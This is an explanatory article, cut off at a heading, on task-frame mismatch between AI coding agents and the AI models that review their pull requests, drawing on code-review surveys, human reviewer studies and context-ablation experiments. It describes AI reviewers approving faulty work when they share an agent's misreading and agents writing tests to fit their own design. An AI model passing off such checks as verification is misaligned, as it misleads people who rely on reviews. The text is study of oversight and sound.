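# Task-frame mismatch between AI agents and AI reviewers

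## What a task frame is and how two models come to hold different ones

Task-frame mismatch occurs when an AI system doing a task and another reviewing the work understand the task differently, in a way that can change the reviewer's verdict. It comes up mostly in software. An AI coding agent (a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands) changes a program, and another model, or another session of the same one, approves the change, rejects it or comments on it. If the reviewer has a different idea of what the change was for, it may approve work that nobody wanted or object to work that was right.

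The requester is the person or organisation whose task it is. The acting agent is the AI system that does the work, and the reviewing model is the AI system that judges it. The requester's intention determines what counts as right, even if they expressed it badly.

### How a change reaches its reviewer

Suppose that a shop's product page hangs whenever the service that supplies prices is down. The requester files an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of bugs and wishes, and assigns it to an agent. The agent works on a branch, a parallel copy of the code, so that nothing it does affects the live version yet. When it finishes, it opens a pull request. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* defines this as a way to document the changes on a branch and to communicate that they are ready to go into the main version. The pull request carries a title, a description and a diff, the list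 of lines that the change adds and removes. Here is a simplified one for the price page:

```
-  price = price_service.get(item)
+  try:
+      price = price_service.get(item, timeout=2)
+  except Timeout:
+      price = saved_prices.latest(item)
```

A minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one. The agent has put a two-second limit on the call to the price service. If the call takes longer, the page shows the last price the shop saved. According to GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests*, the comparison starts from the latest version the two branches had in common, so a reviewer sees what this change introduces but not what other people have done since. A reviewer cannot tell from these five lines whether the shop is willing to show an old price.

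The reviewing model gets the diff and whatever else its operator sends. That can include three kinds of context, and a model may have plenty of one and none of the others. Task context is what the requester asked for and why, as given in the request itself, the linked issue and the requirements. Code context is the code surrounding the change, such as the function that saves old prices and the rule for how long it keeps them. GitHub advises anyone who has trouble understanding the context of a change to open the whole file, which supplies only code context. Working history is the acting agent's conversation, reasoning and intermediate steps, which might include a point where it considered hiding the price and decided against it.

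The model then posts comments on particular lines and sometimes a verdict. The agent or a person revises the change, and somebody or an automatic rule merges it into the main version.

### How common the arrangement is

Late in 2026 LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the questionnaire. Kerner (2026) reported in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* that 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The figure counts organisations that do this at all, so it doesn't measure how many changes are reviewed this way.

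In the same survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it, and 74% said that a human always or usually checks what an AI review tool flags. Checking flags protects against false alarms but does not catch faults the tool missed. The human reviewers may also lack information, since only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's impact on the wider system.

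For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of the developers surveyed, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI in their own reviews. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% agreed that they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

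Public records give lower numbers. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched GitHub events from January 2024 to April 2026 for signatures that AI products leave. They identified 2.83 million pull requests by agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. In 208,145 cases, the author and a reviewer were the same product, such as Copilot reviewing Copilot. The number of such pull requests rose from 97 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third. The counts are lower bounds because they exclude reviews without a recognisable signature. Humans may also have reviewed the same changes.

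*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers only projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, where AI review was much more frequent. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 38.6% had a recorded review, and 58.8% of those were reviewed by AI alone. Including those reviewed by both humans and AI, about 35% of all the agents' pull requests had some AI review. The human share overstates how much reviewing people did, since 28% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool. AI review of agents' pull requests is therefore ordinary practice in busy projects, but it still covers a minority of what agents produce on GitHub overall.

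### The five parts of a task frame

A task frame is a party's working understanding of a task. It has five parts. The table shows them for one possible owner of the price page, a shop that must honour every price it displays.

| Part | The question it answers | This shop's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What should be different afterwards? | Customers can use the page while the price service is down |
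| Scope | What does the task cover? | The product page; the checkout is a separate matter |
| Constraints | What must stay true throughout? | The page never shows a price that may be out of date |
| Permissions | What may the agent touch or do? | Edit the shop's website code; leave the price service alone |
| Test of success | What would show that the work is done? | With the service switched off, the page loads within three seconds and reads "price unavailable" |

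Scope and permissions are easy to confuse. This agent has permission to edit the checkout, which is part of the website code, but the task does not cover the checkout, so editing it would depart from the request. Two frames can match on four parts and differ on the fifth. A reviewing model whose frame has the right goal but lacks the constraint will judge the diff above satisfactory.

A model's "understanding" of its task is shorthand for whatever the instructions, the supplied material and the model's own guesses lead it to treat as the task. Nobody can inspect this frame directly, so observers have to infer it from the model's behavior, which for a reviewing model is what it flags and what it lets through.

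"Task frame" is not a standard term, though researchers who study AI agents have named parts of the problem, such as intent drift and missing context. The underlying idea comes from older studies of people working together. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe how two people in conversation build common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they hold mutually. In this process, which they call grounding, both people try to reach the belief that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. The lack of any sign of misunderstanding is weak evidence of this, so people ordinarily look for positive signs, such as an answer that fits the question. A review without comments gives no such positive sign, because the reviewing model may have understood the request and found the work sound, or it may never have received the request.

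Organisational research extended the idea from conversations to projects. In *Technological Frames*, Orlikowski and Gash (1993) use "technological frame" for the assumptions, expectations and knowledge through which a group in an organisation understands a technology. Frames are congruent when they align on the key points, even if they are not identical. One of the two researchers observed a project in which staff joined design sessions expecting minor changes to their existing system, while the consultants running the sessions believed their job was to build new technology around a redesigned work process. Communication broke down, the staff stopped taking part, and the project was suspended. The closest case to an agent and its reviewer is in *Representational gaps, information processing, and conflict in functionally diverse teams* (Cronin and Weingart, 2007). It defines representational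 gaps as differences between teammates' views of what the team needs to do to succeed, which leave them trying to solve "essentially incompatible problems". People in that position tend to quarrel, which exposes the gap, but when a reviewing model approves a change, there is no quarrel to expose it.

### Five ways three frames can line up

If two frames either match or do not, three parties can stand in exactly five arrangements.

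| Whose frame departs from the requester's | What the review tends to produce |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | Sound verdicts, apart from slips of skill |
| The acting agent's only | A report of a real fault |
| The reviewing model's only | A false alarm: a reported fault in work that is right |
| Both, in the same way | A missed defect: a real fault that the reviewer does not report |
| Both, in different ways | A missed defect and a false alarm, often in the same review |

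The diff above is the same in each of the following cases, and only what the parties have in mind changes. In the first case, the shop would rather show yesterday's prices than none, and both models work on that basis. The reviewing model correctly approves the diff. The code could still contain an ordinary error, for instance if the programming library counts timeouts in milliseconds and the "2" means two thousandths of a second, but a good reviewer could find that without knowing anything about the shop.

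Suppose the shop is the strict one from the earlier table, and only the reviewing model had the rule about prices. The reviewer objects to the saved price, and the agent replaces it with a notice. The review has corrected the error and added one round.

In the relaxed shop example, the reviewing model might assume, as many people would, that an online shop must only show current prices, and so report the saved price as a fault. A human may dismiss this false alarm and lose only the time it took to read, but an agent told to resolve every comment may remove the behaviour the requester wanted.

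The strict shop fares worst when both models take the task to be "keep the page useful during an outage". The agent shows the saved price to meet that goal. The reviewing model checks the timeout, sees that the tests pass, and approves the change with the same goal in mind. The models agree, and the shop ends up advertising prices it may have to honour at a loss.

In the last arrangement, the strict shop's agent is still trying to make a useful page, but the reviewing model thinks the job is to make the connection to the price service more reliable. It asks for three automatic retries, which nobody wanted, and doesn't comment on the saved price, though the review would look thorough to anyone counting comments.

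Agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence that the work is right, and how weak depends on whether their misreadings are independent. Suppose the agent misreads 20 requests in 100. If the reviewing model makes the same misreading in a fifth of those cases, it approves 4 wrong changes for that reason. If it makes the same misreading every time, because it relies on the same vague sentence and fills the gap with the same habits, it approves all 20. Reviews in which the agent and reviewer are the same product, the more common kind in Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, may be closer to the second case, but the data classify products, not the underlying models. A shared product name also doesn't show what information each session had.

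### Where the differences come from

The most obvious source of different task frames is missing task context. A 2026 article from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes an app that an AI agent built for the article's author in about two minutes, to work out when to leave home for the bus. The interface worked, the code handled the transit data properly, and the predicted wait was accurate, but the agent had picked the stop for buses going the wrong way. Nobody had written down which direction the author wanted to go, so no reviewer could have called the code wrong. The article's more serious example is a web function that lets any logged-in user delete any other user's data. The code is tidy and passes every structural safety check, and it is faulty only under a rule that reserves deletion for administrators.

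The author calls this limit the "intent ceiling" and puts about half of all security faults above it. That figure rests on a 2006 book and on tests of static analysers, which are programs that scan code for known patterns of error. None of that evidence concerns AI reviewers, so the figure may not apply to them. A language model also has expectations about what software normally does, and these might well lead it to flag an unguarded delete function, but they don't help it with the bus.

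The agent can also lack context. A handbook on the programming site freeCodeCamp describes a change that worked but broke a rule about code structure the team had built up over years. The information that would have prevented such mistakes existed in code, in a chat thread or in a senior engineer's head, but the agent had no access to it. The tests passed because the agent had written new ones to fit its own design. A reviewing model that judged the change by those tests would have adopted the agent's frame. When the agent writes the pull request description, a fluent account of its interpretation of the task can also lead the reviewer to the same misreading.

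Developers' answers in Newman and colleagues' survey loosely fit this worry. Descriptions lacking needed context had become rarer according to 47% of them and more frequent according to 20%. However, 42% said they now spend extra time on poorly explained changes more often, while 25% said less often. Reviewers lacked the reasons behind changes long before agents wrote any, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) identifies understanding that context as reviewers' main challenge.

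Missing task context is different from missing code context and needs a different remedy. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix. Its purpose was clear, but a reviewer needed to know the rest of the system to catch the problem.

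A second source is an ambiguous request that the two models interpret differently. "The product page hangs when the price service is down" describes a symptom but does not specify a fix. One model may treat showing an old price as a sensible fallback, while the other treats it as a fault. Giving both models the same text does not help, because the text does not specify whether an old price is acceptable. Ambiguity can also lead to extra work. A developer in the interviews described agents adding provisions for needs that may never arise, which prompts the reviewer to ask "do we mean to do that?", and the answer is often no.

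Role instructions can give two models different task frames even when the request is clear. An operator might tell the acting agent to finish the issue with the smallest possible change and keep all tests passing, and tell the reviewing model to act as a strict security auditor and report anything risky. The agent then succeeds by closing the issue, and the reviewer by listing risks. The reviewer may complain that the saved prices are in an unencrypted file, which could be true but irrelevant to what the requester wanted from this change.

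Finally, tasks change during the work. An hour in, the requester tells the agent in chat that the sales department has agreed to old prices for up to a day, and the agent adapts. The issue still has the original wording, so the reviewing model reports a violation when it compares the diff with the issue. The reviewing model had task context, but it was out of date, and the correction was in the working history.

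### Counting the errors

Studies of review usually score a reviewer on precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real. Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 changes are faulty, with one fault each. Twelve of the faults, like the timeout in the wrong unit, are visible from the code. The other eight, like the old price in the strict shop, are visible only to someone who knows the request. One model reviews all 100 changes twice, first without the request and then with it, and makes at most one report per change.

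| | Real faults reported | False alarms | Missed defects | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the request | 9 | 10 | 11 | 9/20 = 45% | 9/19 = 47% | 46% |
| With the request | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15/20 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% | 75% |

Without the request, a stronger model could raise recall from 45% to 60% (12 in 20), but no model could go higher except by guessing. Giving the model the request also reduces false alarms, because some of what looked odd in the code turns out to be what the requester asked for.

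The overall share of correct verdicts would hide most of this. A reviewer that approved all 100 changes unread would get 80 right. The reviewer without the request gets 79 right, by flagging 9 faulty changes and leaving 70 sound ones unflagged.

### Telling mismatch from inability

A reviewer with the right frame can still miss a defect because it fails to follow the code, so a missed defect alone does not show a mismatch. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter can change only what the reviewer is told about the task, keeping the model, diff, surrounding code and role instructions the same, and see whether the verdict changes. For the strict shop, the model would review the bare diff once, and once with the added rule that the page must never show a price that may be out of date. If it objects to the saved price only in the second review, it could find the fault but had lacked information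 about the task. If it objects in neither, it failed despite having the information it needed. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on AI reviewers.

Models give different answers from one run to the next, so the test has to compare rates of each verdict over many runs. Any added text might make a model more cautious, and a third version with unrelated text of the same length would show whether it does. The added text should be the requester's own statement from before anyone saw the change. An instruction such as "Check that the page does not fall back on saved prices" reveals the fault, so a model can act on it without connecting the request to the code. A changed verdict is better only if it moves towards what the requester wanted, which somebody has to establish separately.

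In the invented example, the test separates the 11 defects that the reviewer missed without the request by cause. Suppose the reviewer found the same 9 visible defects in both rounds, and found 6 of the 8 hidden ones only when it had the request. The frame caused those 6 misses. Inability caused the 3 visible defects to be missed in both rounds. The reviewer needed the request to find the last 2 hidden defects but missed them even with it, so supplying the task was necessary but not sufficient.

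## What studies of human reviewers show about understanding a change

Much of the evidence on how people review code comes from Microsoft, where by 2015 more than 50,000 developers regularly used a review tool called CodeFlow. A developer submitted the edited files with a written description and chose the reviewers, who commented on particular lines. This is much like a pull request between an agent and a reviewing model, except that the developers could also talk to each other outside the tool.

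### What reviewers hope to find and what they report

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched 17 developers and testers at Microsoft review a change and interviewed each of them. They also sorted 570 comments from 200 discussion threads by subject, then surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers to test their findings.

Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing for 44% of both the programmers and the managers, but only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) concerned defects. Of those 78, 65 pointed out logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and 6 raised a high-level problem. The largest category of comments, at 29%, was about tidying the code by following better coding practices, making it clearer or removing unused lines. In the second largest, reviewers asked about the reasons for a change and authors explained them.

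Bacchelli and Bird attribute the shortage of comments about defects to a lack of understanding. They didn't ask about understanding in their interviews, but people kept bringing it up. One senior developer said the hardest part of a review was "understanding the reason of the change", and a tester most wanted to know "what instigated the change". In the survey, programmers said that finding defects takes more understanding of a change than any other aim of review, and far more than suggesting improvements. A reviewer can object to a variable's name without knowing why the change was made. Another senior developer recalled reviews where someone commented on the formatting and missed security problems.

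This explanation is plausible, but the data do not establish it, because nobody compared reviewers who understood a change with reviewers who did not. The sample is also biased, because Bacchelli and Bird took only threads with at least two comments. This leaves out every case where a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying. Excluding single-comment threads matters because Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, judged 88% of them useful to the author, against 51% of longer threads. The true share of defect comments could therefore be higher than 14%, and the share of questions and explanations lower.

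A second figure from Microsoft is close to the first. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) report in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that about 15% of comments indicate a possible defect and 50% or more are about long-term maintainability. Their paper is a two-page summary of a talk and doesn't explain how they classified the comments.

The paper's title is also stronger than the number supports. The blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, from Entropic Thoughts, objects that the 15% "says nothing about the defect detection rate". The 15% is the share of review comments that identify defects, which is neither precision nor recall. If reviewers write 100 comments and 15 of them identify real defects, their recall is 100% when the code contained 15 defects and 25% when it contained 60. The 15% therefore does not contradict the much higher numbers from the formal inspection meetings that Michael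 Fagan introduced in the 1970s. According to Kamalı and colleagues, Fagan reported that inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing, which measures recall.

### How much familiarity with the code helps

Bosu and colleagues studied which review comments authors find useful. Seven developers rated 145 comments on their own changes, and the researchers labelled another 844 themselves. They then trained a classifier to predict the labels. It relied mainly on whether the author later edited a line next to the comment and whether somebody had marked the thread as resolved. In testing, it had 89% precision and 85% recall. When run on about 1.5 million comments from five products, it classed roughly two thirds as useful.

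Comments were much more likely to be useful when the reviewer had reviewed the file before. Depending on the product, 32% to 37% of comments from first-time reviewers of a file were useful, compared with 65% to 71% from people who had reviewed it before. The share levelled off between 70% and 80% after about five reviews. Having edited the file made less difference. For the search engine Bing, 71% of comments from reviewers who had edited the file were useful, compared with 60% from those who hadn't. For the email server Exchange, the figures were 63% and 62%.

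Czerwonka and colleagues give nearly the same numbers, with 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code and about 67% by the third review. This is probably not independent confirmation, because Greiler worked on both papers and both concern reviews at Microsoft in the same period.

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Code authors rated a question as not useful if the reviewer asked it only to understand the code, and the researchers' labels followed those ratings. Newcomers presumably ask more of these questions. Bosu and colleagues suggest that newcomers also raise more false alarms because they don't know the design. The researchers did not assign reviewers to files at random, so the people who kept returning to a file may have been better reviewers to begin with or had easier changes to judge.

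It is also hard to tell what kind of knowledge the experienced reviewers had. Most of it was probably code context, such as how the file works and what depends on it. But someone who has reviewed a shop's product page for a year may also remember constraints on the task, such as that the shop must honour every price it displays. Teammates of the author would normally know more about why a change was needed, yet reviewers from other teams wrote slightly more useful comments in all five products. This counts against the idea that knowing the team's purposes made the difference, although authors may have invited those outsiders for their expertise, which would hide any advantage the teammates had.

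Programmers' own accounts fit the numbers. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. In interviews, people who owned the changed files often skipped the description and went straight to the code, while people new to the files looked to the description for "what was changed and why". An owner who skips the description relies on their existing idea of the task. That idea is usually good, but if a request was unusual, the owner would not find out through their normal routine.

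### What confuses reviewers and what they ask

*Confusion in Code Reviews* (Ebert, Castor and colleagues, 2019) describes how reviewers can be unsure about a change's intention, behaviour or effect. Slides for a related project, *Confusion Detection in Code Reviews*, contain examples from Android's public reviews. One reviewer asked, "What's the context? Is this fixing/improving existing code?" Another gave a change the top approval score but added that they didn't "really understand why" one component had moved. Without that remark, nobody would have known that the second reviewer was confused.

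In a longer version of the study, Ebert, Castor and colleagues (2021) analysed review comments and surveyed developers, and identified 30 reasons for confusion, 14 effects and 13 ways of coping. The most prevalent reasons include missing rationale, unfamiliarity with the existing code, and discussion of a solution's non-functional qualities, such as speed, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the blog post *Is confusion a factor when reviewing a code?*. Reviewers therefore commonly lack context about both the task and the code.

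In *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018) sorted 900 threads from three large open-source projects, each opened by a reviewer's question, into seven kinds of information the reviewers wanted. The two most prominent were whether an alternative solution would work and whether the reviewer had understood the code correctly. Checking one's understanding with the code's author is grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense, because the reviewer offers an interpretation and waits for a sign that it is right.

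Neither of these is a direct question about purpose, though a reviewer who asks "so this is meant to cover the offline case?" is checking both at once. Questions about purpose may be more common earlier in development. Pascarella and colleagues cite research on design meetings in three organisations, where most questions were about requirements, particularly what the software was supposed to do. By the time code reaches review, people may assume that somebody has already settled what it should do.

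Researchers have therefore found that not knowing a change's purpose is a frequent source of confusion, but they have not found how often reviewers lack this knowledge. Counting questions cannot measure that rate, because a reviewer who is sure of the wrong purpose does not ask about it. In the strict shop, a reviewer who thinks the task is to keep the page useful during an outage has no reason to ask about saved prices.

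### People who check the work of agents

People who delegate work to an agent normally know what they asked for, so research on them shows how checking can fail even when the checker has the request.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. A brief listed all the requirements, and participants could reopen it at any time, read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

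Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had an outcome. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| What the participant did | Tasks | Defect fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 | No |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | No |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but the wrong one | 5 | No |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 | No |
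| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 | No |
| Recognised the defect through a relevant check and fixed it | 26 | Yes |
| Fixed the defect by another route | 2 | Yes |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, although most of them did check something. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example did not reveal this, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. To find the error, a participant had to spot it in the code or enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the total was not zero.

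Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. After seeing their results from that round, they fixed more defects in the second (18 of 35, compared with 10 of 36), but their confidence did not significantly change. Time spent was a better predictor. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

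The success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason. Skill probably mattered too. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people.

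Missing task context cannot explain these failures, because participants could open the requirements with one click. Many participants failed to turn a requirement into a test that the change could fail. A reviewing model fails in a similar way when it has the request and still approves a change that violates it.

Outside the laboratory, developers describe similar habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Developers set limits for the agent in advance and often drafted a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they gave it small, quick tasks. Most of the checking they described came at the end.

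At that point the developers took shortcuts. Several judged the work by the agent's plan. Others accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, some trusted the agent, and one had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. One developer, however, read and approved every line of code that was going into a larger system.

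Reading the plan is the most defensible of these shortcuts for catching a task-frame mismatch, because a plan shows how the agent interpreted the request. The requester can catch a misreading early but still has to check that the code follows the plan. Giving the same prompt to two different agents and trusting the answer more when they agreed was a weaker habit, because both agents may have filled a gap in the prompt with the same assumption. Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded developers' accounts of what they did but did not inspect the resulting code, so nobody knows how many faults these habits let through.

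### What should carry over to a reviewing model

Interviews and comment counts can show where reviewers say they struggle, and the laboratory study shows where their checking stopped. None of this research can show that more task context helps reviewers detect defects, because nobody told some reviewers the purpose of a change and withheld it from others. Dissanayake and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, but they varied the defect and gave every reviewer the brief.

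Some of these human findings look more likely to apply to models than others. A reviewing model has no memory of the project unless its operator supplies one, so in that respect every review is its first. Unfamiliar files slow people down because, as one programmer told Bacchelli and Bird, they often have to read far more code than the change contains. A model with access to the project can do that reading in minutes and repeat it after every revision, which developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews found tiresome. Its lack of memory is therefore not a good reason to predict that only a third of its comments will be useful. Models should have their greatest advantage over human newcomers in understanding code context. Records from deployed reviewers can better show how useful code authors find AI-written comments in practice.

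Reading more helps a reviewer understand the purpose of a change only if someone wrote that purpose down. Human reviewers can also ask the author. According to Bacchelli and Bird, they asked in person for an explanation 20% to 40% of the time. In the open-source projects that Pascarella and colleagues studied, the median wait for an answer was seven hours. A reviewing model that delivers its verdict within minutes has usually finished before anyone could reply.

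The drift towards easy comments may well carry over to AI reviewers. A reviewer, human or model, who doesn't know what a change is for can still see its formatting and comment on that. People also comment on formatting to avoid hard work when they are tired or hurried, a motive that models don't have. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI assistance reported more low-severity problems but no additional high-severity ones. This fits the prediction, though it doesn't show that the cause was not knowing the purpose of the change.

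Lapses of attention should carry over least from human reviewers to AI reviewers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence even about humans. A model that starts each review in a new session has no run of earlier successes to make it complacent. It is less clear whether the effect of large changes carries over. At Microsoft, the share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change grew, which Bosu and colleagues attributed to the time and effort a thorough review takes. A model might do worse on long inputs for different reasons.

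Generic checking by a model may or may not catch a misreading of the brief. A model can quickly write a test for every line of a brief, which few people have the patience to do, and in the billing task a test of the refund rule would have exposed the fault. Some participants tried to delegate this work. One pasted in the instructions and told the agent to handle edge cases, and another had it write the tests. But an agent's tests can repeat its misreading of the brief, as in freeCodeCamp's example. The same problem arises if a reviewing model, with no colleague to consult, puts its questions to the acting agent. The agent can explain what it was trying to do, but the requester may have wanted something else.

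## Experiments that change what the reviewing model is shown

Researchers have had a model review the same work several times, giving or withholding the request, the surrounding code, or the conversation in which the agent did the work. Nobody ran this comparison on human reviewers. Extra information helped the model reviewers in some experiments and hurt them in others. Differences in the kind of information added explain much of this apparent conflict.

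### Reviewing in the session that did the work

Developers often ask a model to check its work in the same conversation that produced it. The reviewer then has the request, any later corrections and its own earlier reasoning. This context could help the reviewer, because a correction such as the sales department's approval of old prices may exist nowhere else. It could also anchor the reviewer, biasing its new judgement towards conclusions it has already reached.

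Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tried to measure the effect of removing the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each artifact then received five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. A program matched the reported faults to the planted errors by location and wording.

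| Condition | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | The artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second pass in the same session | The whole conversation and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

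Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so the last column is not exactly the harmonic mean of the other two.

The first version of the paper reported that the artifact-only reviewer beat all three others, based on tests of the first run alone, in which that reviewer scored 37.2%. In the other two runs it scored 25.0% and 23.7% and came first in neither. The revised version averages over the runs, and only the advantage over the second pass is statistically significant (p = 0.004, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the conditions were equal). The gap to the fresh session with the request narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.057), and the gap to a single review in the same session is well within chance (p = 0.26).

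These numbers exclude one of the three same-session runs. In that run, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that a model had produced them. With the run included, all three advantages would have been significant. The remaining records are also transcriptions, which Song calls unverified. The Claude session that ran the experiment copied the reviews into structured files without keeping the raw output.

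Even the surviving result has another possible explanation. The specified prompt for the second pass told the reviewer to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. If Song scored that pass on its own, a reviewer that obeyed would have lost credit for the errors it had already reported. This seems to have happened, since the second pass averaged 5.5 faults per review and a single pass averaged 5.6. The reviews also differed in language. In the first run, 20 of the 30 artifact-only reviews were in English, while most of the others were in Korean. The matching program compared their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit.

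The experiment is also a poor test of anchoring because the history contains no arguments for the errors. According to Song's later account, the model planted them in separate sessions after it had written the artifacts. One planted error made a function for counting business days include Saturdays. The conversation that produced the function contains no argument for including them, because the function was correct when it was written. When an agent misreads a real request, its history is likely to contain the reasons for the misreading. The strict shop's agent would have explained why customers are better off seeing yesterday's price, and a reviewer with the history would have read that explanation before seeing the code.

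Song cites a study by Tsui (2026) that comes closer to this problem. Tsui tested 14 open models and found that they often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors from outside. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%. None of the 14 were reasoning models, but for models like them, this is a reason to review in a new session. The study does not show how much of the old session the new one should receive.

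Song's own paper shows that a reviewer with only the artifact can miss a false claim. Fresh sessions reviewed the draft and found 15 errors in one round and 10 in a later one, including invented co-authors in the references. The first version still contained the false claim that the ranking of the conditions held in all three runs. A reviewer would probably have needed the scores for each run to catch it.

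### Withholding the request from a fresh session

Two of Song's conditions used a fresh session, and the reviewer saw the request in only one of them. It did better without the request (28.6%) than with it (23.8%). The significance of this difference is doubtful, and the request may not have caused it, since the prompt with the request also told the reviewer that an AI had produced the text.

In an October 2026 follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song repeated the comparison with three reviewing models from other developers. The study used the same artifacts and errors and added 540 sessions to the original 360. Each new model reviewed every artifact three times with the request and three times without it.

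| Reviewer | F1 with the request | F1 without it | Change | Change if failed sessions count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | +3.0 | +0.9 |

Withholding the request seems to have helped the two weaker reviewers, but Song did not test these differences. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash also depends on how one treats the 14 sessions that crashed or returned unreadable output, because eight of them were Flash reviews without the request.

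When the request was missing, both Gemini models had higher recall and slightly lower precision. Flash, for instance, found 23.9% of the planted errors without the request and 20.0% with it. Song's suggested explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that a reviewer with the requirements checks the artifact against them and overlooks faults that the requirements don't mention.

GPT-5.4's overall score barely changed when it was shown the request, but its scores on code and presentation scripts moved substantially in opposite directions. With the request, it scored 37.2% on code, up from 29.8% without it, and 15.4% on presentation scripts, down from 25.8%. Its score on tutorials changed little. Each figure covers only ten artifacts, so I would not rely on any of them, but the code result doesn't support hiding the request from a code reviewer.

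Whether seeing the request could have helped the reviewer depends on the planted errors. A reviewer can find all the examples Song gives from the artifact and general knowledge: the function that counts Saturdays as business days, a tutorial on login security that signs two kinds of token with the same key, and a presentation script that credits OpenAI with creating MCP, Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to tools. Some of the planted omissions may be exceptions, since what counts as missing can depend on what the user asked for.

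Song also defined each error as a departure from the original draft, and the matching program counted every other reported fault as a false alarm, even a correct one. If the draft was based on a misreading of the request, a reviewer that used the request to catch this would have lost precision. In the earlier invented example, nearly all the faults that counted were like the timeout in the wrong unit, and few if any were like the old price in the strict shop. The experiment can therefore show the harm of giving a reviewer the request, but it leaves out most of the possible benefit.

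In the follow-up's main result, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, both done without the request, together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. Two GPT-5.4 reviews came close to the mixed pair. On the 145 errors for which Song could compare them, they found 76 and the mixed pair found 82. Adding GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a stronger reviewer, not because it was a different model. These errors also cannot show whether two models misread the same request in different ways.

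### When the request defines the fault

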